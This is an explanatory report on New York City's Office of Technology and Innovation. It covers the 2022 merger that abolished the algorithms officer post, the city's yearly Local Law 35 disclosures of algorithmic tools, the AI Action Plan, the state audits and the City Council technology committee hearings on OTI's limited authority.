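# New York City Council oversight of the Office of Technology and Innovation and city use of AI

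## What did Executive Order 3 of 2022 change?

*Executive Order 3* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2022), issued by Mayor Eric Adams on January 19, 2022, created the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) as New York City's central technology agency. OTI runs shared technology for other city agencies, oversees cybersecurity and information privacy, and guides agencies in their use of algorithms and artificial intelligence. The order brought several technology offices together under one chief. It also ended the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, which the previous mayor, Bill de Blasio, had created in 2019. That officer guided agencies on software that helps them make decisions, such as which child-abuse investigations get an extra review or which pupil gets a seat at which school. In November 2025 the City Council passed laws requiring the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability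 to do much the same work.

### The mayor, the Council and its committee

New York's mayor runs the executive branch, appoints and can dismiss the head of OTI, and can rearrange offices by executive order within the limits of the city charter, the city's basic law. The City Council is the legislature, and it assigns oversight of OTI to its Committee on Technology, which Jennifer Gutiérrez chaired from 2022 to 2025 and Carmen De La Rosa chairs in 2026. The committee can call officials to public hearings and ask for records and figures, and the charter allows it to compel sworn testimony and documents. The Council also negotiates the yearly budget with the mayor and votes on it. Its finance staff brief members on each agency beforehand. *Report to the Committee on Finance and the Committee on Technology* (Kabore, 2022) is one such briefing. The Council can also pass local laws, over the mayor's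 veto if two thirds of members agree. It cannot hire or fire the head of OTI or give OTI's staff orders. It can override an executive order only by passing a law, while a new mayor can revoke a previous mayor's order by signing a new one.

### The Algorithms Management and Policy Officer

The post grew out of a Council law. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the mayor to convene a task force on "automated decision systems", meaning computerized algorithms that make decisions or help people make them. The law put six topics to the group:

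- which systems deserve scrutiny
- how a person could get an explanation of a decision
- how to test whether a system bears harder on people of a particular race, age or other protected group
- how to deal with harm from such a system
- what to publish
- whether the city could archive old systems

De Blasio appointed officials and outside experts to the task force in May 2018. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reported that it collected more than 400 recommendations and struggled with the law's definition, which was broad enough to cover a potentially unmanageable number of tools. Members sometimes gave up specific proposals for general ones to reach consensus. They never agreed on a definition, as MuckRock reported in *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Their most concrete proposal was a central body in city government with enough staff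 and money to write policy, review what agencies reported and develop a method for detecting harm.

In *Governing by Algorithms* (Kings County Politics, 2019), de Blasio's office said that 19 of the 20 members and chairs had reached consensus. Meredith Whittaker, a former member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a New York University research group, thought the report reflected the city's own view and complained that efforts to change specific policies had been "scrapped".

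Mayor de Blasio responded on November 19, 2019, with *Executive Order No. 50* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2019). It placed the new officer in the Mayor's Office of Operations, which manages projects and tracks performance across agencies, and assigned the officer ten duties, from writing governing principles to investigating complaints. Agencies had to cooperate, but the order did not let the officer block a tool. Rashida Richardson, then AI Now's policy research director, argued in AI Now Institute's *New York City couldn't pry open its own black box algorithms* that the role had neither the mandate nor the power to reveal what systems agencies were using. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) that the city had not budgeted for the post, though the order promised staff and resources within 90 days.

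The officer reported to the director of Operations, but for about a year Jeff Thamkittikasem held both positions. He also chaired the task force and was the first person to serve as officer. He was acting officer in February 2020, when he told City & State about the search for a permanent one (*Talking algorithms with Jeff Thamkittikasem*, 2020), and he still held both titles when the NYC Mayor's Office of Operations issued its *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* for 2020.

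Alex Foard took the post later in de Blasio's term. He told City & State, for *New York City embarks on creating an AI strategy* (2023), that most of the early work went into transparency about tools already in use. The 2020 summary refers to a "team" but doesn't give its size. Matthew Fraser, the Chief Technology Officer (CTO) under Adams, told Wray, in *New York City creates Director of AI role*, that the workload was too big for an office of one or two people. Fraser took over the office's duties and his remark is not a staff count, but it is consistent with the office having produced little beyond reporting. The team wrote criteria for the tools that agencies had to report and published a first list of 16. It planned to create channels for public inquiry next. When Adams ended the post, the city still had no policies on fair and responsible use and no way to handle complaints, according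 to a state comptroller's audit that City & State covered in *State comptroller* (2023).

### The order, section by section

Section 1 of Executive Order 3 renamed the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications (DoITT) as OTI, except in contracts, court documents and other places where the law requires the old name. Legally, OTI is therefore DoITT with more offices. Council finance staff still used the old name in Kabore's budget report of May 2022 and in Kabore's *Report on the Fiscal 2024 Preliminary Plan* in spring 2023. Section 2 made the CTO, whom the mayor appoints, the head of the agency.

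Sections 3 and 4 kept three offices and eliminated one post. Cyber Command, the Office of Data Analytics and the Office of Information Privacy each have their own section of the charter. A mayor cannot abolish them by executive order, so Adams "continued" all three and moved them inside OTI. The algorithms officer existed only under de Blasio's Executive Order 50. Adams "discontinued" the post in section 4 and revoked that order, along with six older ones, in section 10.

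Section 5 gave OTI authority over citywide information technology, information security, information privacy and telecommunications. The list does not mention algorithms, though most algorithmic tools would count as information technology on an ordinary reading. Section 6 set reporting lines, and section 7 gave the CTO discretion to create oversight committees. Sections 8 and 9 directed other agencies to cooperate. The order took effect immediately.

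Executive Order 3 abolished the algorithms post, gave its general duties to OTI as a whole (without mentioning Data Analytics in that connection), and provided for the transfer of employees "as soon as practicable". Many short accounts of the merger instead say that the post simply moved into a larger agency. Wray, for example, wrote that it "was folded back into the Office of Data Analytics". City Hall encouraged this idea. On the day Adams signed the order, the NYC Mayor's Office issued a press release, *Mayor Adams Creates More Efficient Government by Consolidating City Tech Agencies* (2022), that listed an "Algorithms Management and Policy Office" among the bodies OTI would oversee.

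In practice, the work and at least one of the people carried over. Foard moved to OTI as executive director for research and collaboration and was still answering the committee's questions about algorithm reporting in October 2024, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI staffing for Local Law 35 and AI initiatives* (2024). OTI also finished the list of tools for 2021 using the definitions in the order Adams had just revoked, as it explained in its *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools*, but the city no longer had a named official with a written list of duties.

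### Which duties survived

The two orders contain a nearly identical sentence about guiding agencies and educating the public. Their more detailed provisions have very little in common.

| De Blasio's order, 2019 | Adams's order, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Guide agencies in the development, responsible use and assessment of algorithmic tools | Survives, as a task for OTI |
| Plan and carry out a strategy to engage and educate the public | The duty to engage and educate survives; the strategy does not |
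| Establish governing principles | Absent |
| Design a framework for identifying, ranking and assessing tools | Absent, apart from the general word "assessment" |
| Develop policies on fair and responsible use | "Responsible use" survives; the word "fair" and the duty to write policies do not |
| Set rules for agencies' reports on their tools | Absent (Local Law 35 of 2022 separately requires yearly reports) |
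| Maintain a public platform for comments, questions and information | Absent |
| Handle information requests from people affected by a tool | Absent |
| Receive, investigate and address complaints of harm | Absent |
| Follow research and best practice | Absent |
| Report every two years to the mayor and the Council's Speaker, and publish the report | Absent |
| Convene a steering committee of senior officials every quarter | No set committee; the CTO decides |
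| Convene an advisory committee of seven, three of them the Speaker's appointees, with a public meeting each year | No set committee; the CTO decides |
| Name a liaison in each agency | Absent; agencies owe OTI general cooperation on technology |

The complaints provision matters most to residents. De Blasio's officer never built the complaint system it required, so residents did not lose a working service when Adams removed the requirement. In August 2026, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, was still criticizing the city for having no formal process for public concerns about AI, in a statement to City & State for *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

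Published policy has fared better, since OTI eventually wrote AI principles for agencies. *Artificial Intelligence Principles Definitions* cites Executive Order 3 as OTI's authority for them. The order's general wording was evidently enough for OTI to act on when it chose to, though it set no task that OTI could fail to complete.

Under de Blasio's order, the Speaker of the Council filled three advisory seats and received a progress report every two years. Adams's order provided for neither, so the committee had to get its information through hearings, the budget and legislation.

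### Who reports to whom

Before the merger the algorithms officer worked under the director of Operations. So did two of the offices that Adams moved: the Mayor's Office of Operations included both Data Analytics and Information Privacy, as the NYC Mayor's Office noted in *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (2019). Since January 2022 the heads of Data Analytics, Information Privacy and Cyber Command have reported to the CTO, who under the order reports to the First Deputy Mayor. The mayor still appoints all three. Their daily superior, though, now runs a technology agency, where for Data Analytics and Information Privacy it used to be the office that manages performance across the whole of city government. (What the privacy office could still decide after the move came up later in the committee's hearings.)

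### The case for merging

Adams said the city's technology offices were "disjointed", each with its own vision and not talking to one another, Wray reported in *NYC mayor consolidates technology agencies*. According to the preamble to his order, the offices also answered to different deputy mayors, and consolidating them would bring "significant cost savings", though Adams put no figure on the savings. When reporters asked about layoffs, he said the city would look for duplicate jobs, mainly in upper management, according to City & State in *Adams orders consolidation of city tech agencies under one authority*. He also wanted one leader whom he could hold to account for projects such as MyCity, a planned single website for city services and benefits.

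The merger also had support outside City Hall. Council Member Robert Holden, who had chaired the Committee on Technology, had introduced legislation to merge the offices. Noel Hidalgo of the civic technology group BetaNYC welcomed the order after what he described as pronounced failures of government technology during the pandemic. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC, who had sat on the algorithms task force and had praised the creation of the officer in 2019, also welcomed it. In May 2021, Cornell Tech's Urban Tech Hub had instead recommended breaking up DoITT and appointing a deputy mayor for technology to oversee the separate agencies.

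Almost none of this argument concerned algorithms. On that subject, the administration claimed that a big central agency would have more authority over other agencies than a small office had, as Foard told City & State in early 2023. When the reporter asked for evidence, a spokesperson cited a cybersecurity training academy and a program of free internet and basic cable for public housing residents. OTI was then advertising for a director of AI and machine learning, and City & State (2024) reported that the job took nearly a year to fill.

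### Later judgements, and the Office of Data Analytics

The merger was supposed to make the MyCity project possible. The New York City Comptroller reported in *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) that, after more than four years and $100 million, OTI had built a platform of common services and put an existing childcare application online, but had "very little else to show". This counts against the promise that a single chain of command would deliver results, though one troubled project does not prove that the merger was a mistake.

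A more direct challenge came the same month, December 2025, from Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government. Martha Norrick, a former director of the Office of Data Analytics, drafted the group's report, *Mayor Mamdani Must Fully Harness City Tech*, for the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, after interviewing former city technology managers and others. Adams had objected to the separation between technology offices, but Norrick argues that a stand-alone technology agency further separates technology from the people who run services. The report therefore asks the mayor to turn OTI back into DoITT, which would supply shared infrastructure and keep cybersecurity. Data Analytics would leave OTI and report to the Deputy Mayor for Operations. The privacy office and the 311 help line would also leave, and no technology chief would hold the rank of deputy mayor.

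Norrick's experience inside the office is a reason to take the diagnosis seriously, though a former director could be expected to want the office placed higher in the city's organization chart. The report never mentions the algorithms officer, so it offers little support for bringing the post back. It recommends treating AI as normal technology, never letting it speak or decide for the government, and keeping the AI policy team close to the lawyers and purchasing staff, because so much AI reaches agencies through purchasing.

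Mamdani kept the merged agency. In February 2026 he named Lisa Gelobter as CTO and head of OTI, responsible for infrastructure, cybersecurity and data management (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Announces Key Appointments to Three City Agencies*, 2026).

The Office of Data Analytics still exists, as the charter requires, but it now appears to be a division of OTI. In May 2026, OTI was recruiting a deputy commissioner to lead it (NYC Office of Technology and Innovation, *Chief Analytics Officer/Deputy Commissioner, Data Analytics*, 2026). In the job notice, OTI refers to "formerly independent offices", but the office was part of Operations in 2019. The notice also puts the team that publishes the city's open data under the new deputy commissioner. Five months earlier, Reinvent Albany was urging the city to move that team from DoITT into Data Analytics, so either the team had since moved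 or OTI and Reinvent Albany disagree about where it sat.

Public staffing figures cover only the open data team. In March 2026 it had four analysts and coordinators and two student fellows, according to BetaNYC's *Testimony to the NYC Council for 2026 Preliminary Budget Hearing Technology* (2026). Reinvent Albany's *Testimony to NYC Council on Open Data Team Budget March 18 2026* (2026) lists five more people who worked on the team, full- or part-time, before the pandemic: a director of open data, a director of civic engagement, a project manager and two data engineers. Both groups measure from before COVID, about two years before Adams signed his order, so the merger may not have caused the loss of those posts.

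## What does the city disclose about its algorithms, and what is missing?

The city's main public record of its algorithms is the report OTI publishes each March under Local Law 35. The Council passed the law in December 2021, and it took effect without a mayor's signature on January 14, 2022, five days before Adams signed Executive Order 3. Agencies had already filed similar lists under de Blasio's Executive Order 50. Because a local law now requires the reporting, a mayor cannot revoke the requirement by executive order.

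### How a tool gets into the report

The New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) requires each agency to report every algorithmic tool it used at least once during a calendar year. Agencies file by December 31, and OTI has until March 31 to compile their filings into a report for the mayor and the Speaker. OTI publishes the report online, though the law does not require it to, and has also released it as open data since the 2023 edition.

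For each tool, agencies report the name, the purpose, the data and their source, how staff use the results, any vendor's role and when use began. The law does not require agencies to disclose a tool's error rate, its cost or the results of any bias tests.

In its *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), OTI breaks the legal definition into three tests. A tool has to meet all of them:

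- **Data analysis:** it uses machine learning, artificial intelligence, predictive analytics or something similar.
- **Decision-making:** it makes decisions about policies and how to carry them out, or helps people make them.
- **Public impact:** those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

The city's disclosures exclude spreadsheets, spellcheckers and purely internal tools, such as software for ordering supplies. The public-impact test is the most open to dispute, and OTI has tried to narrow it. OTI's *Artificial Intelligence* principles define a tool as having a material impact if it limits someone's rights, determines who gets a benefit or how much, changes a person's risk of harm, or produces or edits information for the public.

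OTI starts each cycle by sending agencies guidance, then meets with them over several months to answer questions. Each agency decides which of its tools meet the tests and certifies its answer. OTI then asks agencies about their submissions and prepares the text for the public. OTI's *NYC Use Guidance* on generative AI lists an "Agency Algorithmic Tools Liaison" among the officials staff may need to consult, so the liaison role from de Blasio's order seems to have survived in practice.

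The law also bars agencies from disclosing information if doing so would break another law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. It does not require agencies or OTI to say how many tools they have left out for those reasons.

### One entry: choosing child-welfare cases for review

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child-welfare agency, carries out about 50,000 investigations a year. Its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them while they are still open. Since May 2018 ACS has used a model to choose which ones.

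On day 10 of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The highest score among the children becomes the score for the investigation, and the unit reviews the highest-ranked cases. If reviewers find gaps in documentation or practice, they raise them with the field office. Neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores.

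The tool clearly meets the data-analysis test, since ACS trained the model by machine learning on 815,284 observations from investigations closed between 2012 and 2022. It meets the decision-making test almost as clearly, because its ranking determines which cases the unit reviews. Public impact is less obvious, but a review can change how the field office handles a case, and with it a child's risk of harm. ACS stresses that, apart from selecting cases for review, the tool plays no part in decisions about services or interventions for a family. An agency that wanted to report fewer tools could call that internal quality control. ACS has reported the tool every year from 2023 to 2025, but it does not publish its reasoning on the three tests, so the reasoning given here is inferred.

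Readers learn more by comparing editions than by reading one. OTI's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), which covers 2024, shows that ACS was still ranking cases that year with the same model, trained on data from April 2014 to April 2016. During 2025, ACS retrained the model, partly because policies and practices had changed, and extended it to families on a separate track called CARES. ACS also stopped the model from collecting identifying information other than the case number.

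The same resident cannot learn how often the model is right, or whether it treats some groups of families unfairly. City & State reported in 2023 that state auditors saw evidence that ACS takes steps against bias in its AI tools, including this one, but the public entry contains none of that evidence.

### From 31 tools to 86

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one | What changed in the reporting |
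|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | First year under Local Law 35 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | Four new questions; open data release |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 | Twelve agencies join; OTI clarifies that tools producing public information count |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 | Two agencies join; new questions on autonomy and frequency of use |

For 2025, 58 agencies took part, and 39 of them reported no tools. The record numbers are partly evidence of a commitment to transparency, as OTI says, but some of the growth comes from new use. ACS, for example, began using another model in February 2025 to pick out families in prevention services whose planning conferences may need closer attention. City & State's *How NYC government is using AI* lists other new tools, including cameras that record loud mufflers and a feature in the 311 app that matches a resident's photo to a type of complaint.

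Other entries are older tools that agencies had not reported before. The Department of Youth and Community Development listed no tools for 2024 and five for 2025. One of the five is a chatbot, in use since 2020, that handles an average of 2,100 requests a day. Another, which cuts podcast video into clips for social media, dates from 2024.

New agencies added few tools to the report. The twelve that joined for 2024 brought one, an image generator, and the two that joined for 2025 brought two. OTI probably had more effect when it clarified in 2024 that software which creates or edits public information belongs in the report. Agencies then had to list ChatGPT when staff used it to write social media captions. The Department of Environmental Protection even listed a free version of Google's Gemini used to make an icon for an app.

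The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the city relies on algorithms, because the icon and the child-welfare model each count as one entry. The Department of Health and Mental Hygiene has the longest list, with 17 entries. In the 2024 edition, its tools included several standard programs for processing genetic sequences in the laboratory.

Tools also disappear from the list, sometimes without a clear explanation. According to OTI, ACS reported a model for 2023 that recommended closing low-risk investigations early; caseworkers did not know that the recommendation came from machine learning. ACS's entries for 2024 omit the model, so readers cannot tell whether the agency stopped using it. Health + Hospitals, which runs the public hospitals, listed one tool for 2023 but does not appear in the two later tables.

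The City Council is also missing from the 2024 and 2025 tables. Foard told the committee in October 2024 that OTI had asked 24 more offices, including the Council, to take part, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*. Twelve agencies joined that year.

### The count of tools "identified"

Earlier reports gave both the number of tools agencies had identified and the number they had reported, but the 2023 edition gave only the number reported. When Gutiérrez asked why at the October 2024 hearing, Foard attributed the change to the move from Executive Order 50 to Local Law 35, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*. He said reports from then on would follow the law.

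That explains why OTI no longer had to give the figure, since the law requires agencies to report only the tools that meet its definition. But the law doesn't prevent OTI from publishing more, so OTI's choice to stop needs another explanation. The timing is also a little odd, because OTI may have published the second figure for a year in which Local Law 35 already applied. Gutiérrez said that all reports before 2023 had both numbers, and she may have been including the report for 2022.

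For 2020, agencies reported 23 tools to the city and the city published 16, according to City & State's account of a state comptroller's audit. Some of the missing tools came from the Department of Probation, and the city advised that they did not need to be disclosed. Outsiders could at least infer from a gap between the two figures that someone had considered a tool and left it out. That information is lost in the present format, where an agency that considered ten tools and decided that none met the tests could appear in the table with a zero, just like an agency that had never looked.

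### Nobody checks the list

Foard told the committee that every agency had complied in all four years of reporting. An agency complies by responding and certifying its own answer. When Gutiérrez asked whether OTI could do more to check that a submission was complete, Foard said that OTI sometimes goes back and forth with agencies but that "we accept that certification", according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). This arrangement missed the youth department's chatbot. The department reported nothing for 2023 or 2024 while the chatbot was running, and OTI counted the department as a participant both times.

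Gutiérrez had found other possible omissions in the state audit. The Department of Education used Teach to One 360, which creates personalized lesson plans, and TeachFX, but neither was in the 2022 or 2023 reports. In citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on discrepancies between state comptroller's audit and agency reports* (2024), Foard said he did not know why the department had left them out and repeated the three tests. The tools may have failed one of those tests, but the department does not have to explain omissions, so outsiders cannot tell.

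The Department of Buildings reported zero tools in every edition from 2023 to 2025. It told state auditors that it uses no AI itself but allows approved private inspectors to use AI when they examine building facades. It also told them that it did not think overseeing this use was its job. Local Law 35 covers tools that "the agency has used", so the zero may well be correct, but the public gets no information about software that may help decide whether a facade is safe. Gutiérrez asked OTI to raise the matter with the department, and Foard agreed to look back at what OTI had.

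Agencies are also inconsistent in how they report the tools they do disclose. Gutiérrez complained that some gave the vendor as "N/A" while others described the contract. Foard replied that contracts or other obligations may prevent an agency from answering as others do, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's role in standardizing Local Law 35 responses*. Such obligations cannot explain every case. In the 2024 edition, the Commission on Racial Equity reported using Adobe Express and noted that the training data belonged to Adobe, but entered "N/A" for the vendor.

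OTI has been improving the form. It held four sessions at Queens library branches in the summer of 2025, with 10 to 30 people at each, and afterwards asked agencies for fuller descriptions of data and vendors. It also added a question about where the public can read more about a tool. These changes improve the entries but don't address the tools that agencies leave out.

### What the AI Action Plan produced

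Local Law 35 was not meant to inventory all of the city's AI, since much of it falls outside the law's definition. The law also sets no rules for using a tool. OTI took up both problems in *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2023), which it wrote after consulting more than fifty city employees and ten outside organizations. The plan's 37 actions fall under seven initiatives, which include governance, public engagement, staff skills and purchasing.

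In the first year, OTI published AI principles and preliminary guidance on generative AI, and held public listening sessions. It set up a steering committee of leaders from 16 agencies and an advisory network of outside experts. Later it wrote training material for city staff and, in December 2025, its *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025). It also drafted a policy and a process for assessing the risks of AI projects, and tested them on several projects.

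OTI reports progress by adding together actions it has finished and actions it has merely begun. The first *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) gives that total as 30, though its own table adds up to 32. Twelve days later OTI told the committee 31, according to the summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024). By the second *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025), the total was 35. The tables allow a stricter count:

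| Status | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24 | 27 |
| In progress | 8 | 8 |
| To come | 5 | 2 |

OTI therefore finished three actions in the second year. Ten are still open, including most of those that would let the city control how agencies use AI: risk assessment and project review, monitoring of tools already in use, purchasing standards, and a division of responsibilities between OTI and the agencies. Many of the finished actions consist of exploring, identifying or convening.

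A directory of the AI tools that agencies buy is also unfinished. It could fill the largest gap in the Local Law 35 report, and OTI told the committee that it would complement the yearly list, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 1024 centralized list of approved AI tools* (2024). OTI originally planned to complete the directory within 12 months, then changed the target to "initiate" it in that time. A year later, OTI made much the same change to the target for the purchasing standards, with a 24-month deadline. Both actions now count toward the 35.

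The plan has done very little to bind agencies. OTI wrote in it that the 2022 merger gave the office new authority to set citywide policies and procedures, but the principles only "encourage" agencies to consider them. Foard called the principles "strict guidelines and best practices" and confirmed that they were not mandatory, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Non-mandatory nature of OTI's AI principles* (2024).

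The guidance on generative AI is firmer in places. Most of it covers what staff "should" do, such as checking a chatbot's citations or disclosing that AI helped write a text. Under the cybersecurity section, staff "must" use city-managed accounts and may not enter sensitive city data into free web tools, but those rules are based on existing cybersecurity policy. The guidance also marks reporting under Local Law 35 as required because the law already requires it. None of the new recommendations in these documents are binding on agencies.

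### The state comptroller's two audits

The most thorough outside review was a February 2023 audit by the office of DiNapoli, the state comptroller. It covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled four agencies: the Administration for Children's Services and the police, education and buildings departments. City & State reported the audit's main conclusion, that the city "does not have an effective AI governance framework" and that each agency had taken its own approach.

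The auditors found that in the 25 months Executive Order 50 was in effect, the city set up a system for reporting tools but not the policies or complaint process that the order required. None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purposes of its tools or the results of using them, and only ACS kept detailed records. The police cited a federal evaluation of their facial recognition software, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed it or decided what level of accuracy they would accept.

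The auditors also warned that pilot tools could go undisclosed. As written, Local Law 35 is stricter, since it covers any tool an agency used even once, with no exception for pilots.

City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration and a different structure, and that the merger put the city in a strong position to take a more centralized approach. The point about timing was fair, since only about the last ten months of the audit period came after Executive Order 3. DiNapoli's office later followed up to test the prediction about centralization.

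It published the follow-up on August 27, 2026. The 2023 audit had made three recommendations, as Smart Cities Dive summarized them: adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in policy, and put policies in place to create an effective governance structure. As of April 2026, OTI had "partially implemented" all three. The auditors gave the city credit for its definitions, its preliminary guidance, the steering committee and a start on risk assessment. OTI had still not:

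- developed requirements for approving AI tools
- created procedures to ensure the quality of data
- arranged to monitor accuracy and bias
- defined acceptable use of AI

The risk-assessment process was still in development. OTI had listed it as "in progress" in both October 2024 and October 2025. Agencies that went through an assessment did so on a "consultative or voluntary basis", City & State reported. The auditors also found continuing disagreement over what counts as AI and no complete inventory of the tools agencies use. The city still relied on agencies to report on themselves more than three years after the first audit.

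Ray Legendre, a spokesperson for OTI, said the office appreciated the comptroller's partnership and was reviewing the recommendations. He pointed to the record number of tools in the March 2026 report as a foundation to build on under Gelobter. A report with a record number of entries can still leave out a great deal, so the count does little to answer the finding about completeness. According to City & State, OTI had by then issued no new guidance of its own under Mamdani on how agencies should use AI.

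## What did the Committee on Technology learn from its hearings?

In four years of hearings, the committee got a rough answer about who at OTI works on algorithms, but apparently no separate budget figure for that work. It got a clearer answer about OTI's authority. OTI regards itself as an adviser, and its witnesses say it cannot make an agency report or change a tool. The committee also spent a lot of time on MyCity, which OTI was building itself, and a later audit casts doubt on several things OTI told members about it.

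### Staff and money

The first budget hearing after the merger took place in March 2022, the month the city's open data law turned ten. Hidalgo (2022), in *Written testimony for DoITT / OTI Budget Hearing FY 2023*, told the committee about one concrete benefit of the merger. The complete open data team, previously split between DoITT and the Mayor's Office, sat together for the first time, which he had wanted for years.

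Adams had abolished the algorithms officer's post and the steering and advisory committees. Hidalgo asked how the city was rethinking their responsibilities and when the public could expect "the same level of accountability". He added that he had not yet seen a detailed breakdown of the reorganization or of OTI's new budget.

The committee got its best answer on staffing at the October 28, 2024 hearing on automated decision systems. Gutiérrez asked how many employees worked on the Local Law 35 report. Foard listed roles instead of giving a number, according to the transcript on citymeetings.nyc. One person, the algorithms reporting manager, focused on the law, while Foard and the director of AI and machine learning oversaw all of OTI's AI work. Gutiérrez then asked how many people were working on the AI principles and the Action Plan. Foard said it was "the same set of individuals", who drew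 on other expertise within the agency when they needed it.

That makes at least three people. Foard didn't say whether the director had staff or how much time OTI's lawyers and privacy specialists put in. But Fraser had said that the old algorithms office had too much work for one or two people, and the core group Foard described was only slightly larger and also had a 37-point plan to carry out.

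Fraser does not appear to have given the committee a figure for AI staff or AI spending. Going by the chapter summaries on citymeetings.nyc, AI took up roughly 12 minutes of the March 8, 2024 budget hearing, which ran for more than two hours. None of the chapters covers the number of people working on AI. When members asked whether the AI steering committee had its own money, Fraser said there was no specific funding for the plan's committees.

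A year later, on March 10, 2025, Fraser reported that the whole agency had $743.2 million in operating funds, of which $176.9 million paid for 1,545 full-time positions. citymeetings.nyc's *OTI budget overview for fiscal year 2026* (2025) shows no separate AI line in that summary. Foard's three people would be about 0.2 percent of those positions.

The first clear sum appeared in the budget passed in summer 2026, which included $1.4 million for six employees, not yet hired, of the future Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). That would be twice as many people as in the group Foard named.

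By then Hidalgo had become less enthusiastic about the merger. The open data team he had praised was short of staff and behind on its work. Of the 978 datasets that could update automatically, the city had automated 581 and had 353 in a backlog, according to *Testimony to the NYC Council for Preliminary Budget Hearing* (2026), which Reinvent Albany and BetaNYC submitted jointly. The two groups asked the Council to fund 11 full-time staff, including at least three software developers.

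In *Testimony to the NYC Council for 2026 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, Hidalgo (2026) recommended moving away from a centralized "Tech Czar" model. He wanted the city to give Open Data, Data Analytics and 311 more resources and then consider placing them under the Deputy Mayor for Operations. Bringing the team together had solved the problem he complained about before 2022, but it had not kept the team staffed.

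### What OTI can make other agencies do

Fraser often described his responsibilities broadly. In March 2025 he told the committee that he had "led the city's vast tech portfolio under executive order three" since the administration's first day, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Introduction and overview of OTI's role*. But when members asked about particular technologies, OTI's witnesses tended to describe a much smaller role.

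Facial recognition is the best example, because members asked about it at three hearings. On June 10, 2024, Robert Holden asked how the city uses it to improve public safety. Chantal Senatus, OTI's deputy commissioner for legal matters, said that OTI reviews biometric recognition, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints. The transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *How accurate and regulated is facial recognition technology within New York City* (2024) shows that when Holden asked what the police do with it, she treated that as a matter for the police. Shahana Hanif then asked for OTI's own position on agencies' use of the technology. The answer covered balancing privacy and security and offices working together, but gave no position, according to citymeetings.nyc's *What is OTI's stance on the use of facial recognition technology* (2024).

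OTI also declined to comment on that day's bills about biometrics and data privacy, saying it had no jurisdiction. The hearing was mainly about cybersecurity, but on that subject OTI would say only that it audits city systems "periodically", according to the New York City Council's *Committee on Technology Holds Oversight Hearing on Cybersecurity of NYC Agencies* (2024). OTI said it withheld details because the hearing was public. Members reasonably accepted that some security information has to stay confidential, but a policy on facial recognition hardly needs the same secrecy.

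In October 2024, Gutiérrez asked what happens to an agency that doesn't follow OTI's AI principles. Foard could not point to any specific means of enforcement, according to the chapter summaries on citymeetings.nyc. When she asked who monitors a tool from the first idea through to daily use, Foard said OTI was still developing a monitoring process, and that it was too early to know whether the process would let OTI recommend that an agency stop using a tool. They also disagreed about whether OTI needed formal agreements with agencies to get them to follow the principles.

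Gutiérrez kept returning to Executive Order 3, which gives OTI authority over citywide information technology. Foard treated the order mainly as the foundation for OTI's approach. Instead of addressing her question, he said the order had brought together the relevant expertise from Cyber Command, the privacy office and Data Analytics, according to citymeetings.nyc's *OTI's role in developing and implementing city's information technology policies* (2024).

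The committee didn't always get the facts right, even when OTI supplied them. In its release about the October hearing, the New York City Council (2024) reported that OTI had "completed" 31 of the 37 actions in its AI plan, but Foard's figure also included actions that OTI had only begun.

### The biometrics hearing of March 2, 2026

The plainest account of OTI's authority came under the new administration, at a committee hearing on two bills. One would ban biometric recognition in places such as stores and restaurants, and the other would limit facial recognition in apartment buildings. Both largely exempt the government, but members also asked what city agencies do with such technology. The hearing took place on March 2, according to *Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), which the consumer protection department submitted for it. News coverage says it was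 Gelobter's first day as CTO.

Foard, by then an assistant commissioner, represented OTI. He told members that OTI cannot force agencies to report tools or change the ones they use, according to StateScoop's *NYC oversight hearing exposes gaps in agencies' use of AI, surveillance tools*. OTI coordinates the yearly report and advises agencies in writing and one to one.

He was also open about how little OTI can see. It has no complete list of agencies that collect biometric data, only the tools that agencies report under Local Law 35. He could name three from the 2024 report:

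- the police department's facial recognition, which it uses in investigations
- the Department of Investigation's facial recognition, for internal investigations
- the DNA database at the Office of Chief Medical Examiner

An agency could also collect fingerprints or face scans without using an algorithm to make decisions, and OTI's algorithm team would not see that collection. Foard pointed out that a separate city law on identifying information governs it, but for a full answer he would have to "take that back" to the chief privacy officer, who also works at OTI. OTI came to a hearing on biometric data without that office's answer, even though Foard had presented having the privacy office in-house as one of OTI's strengths sixteen months earlier.

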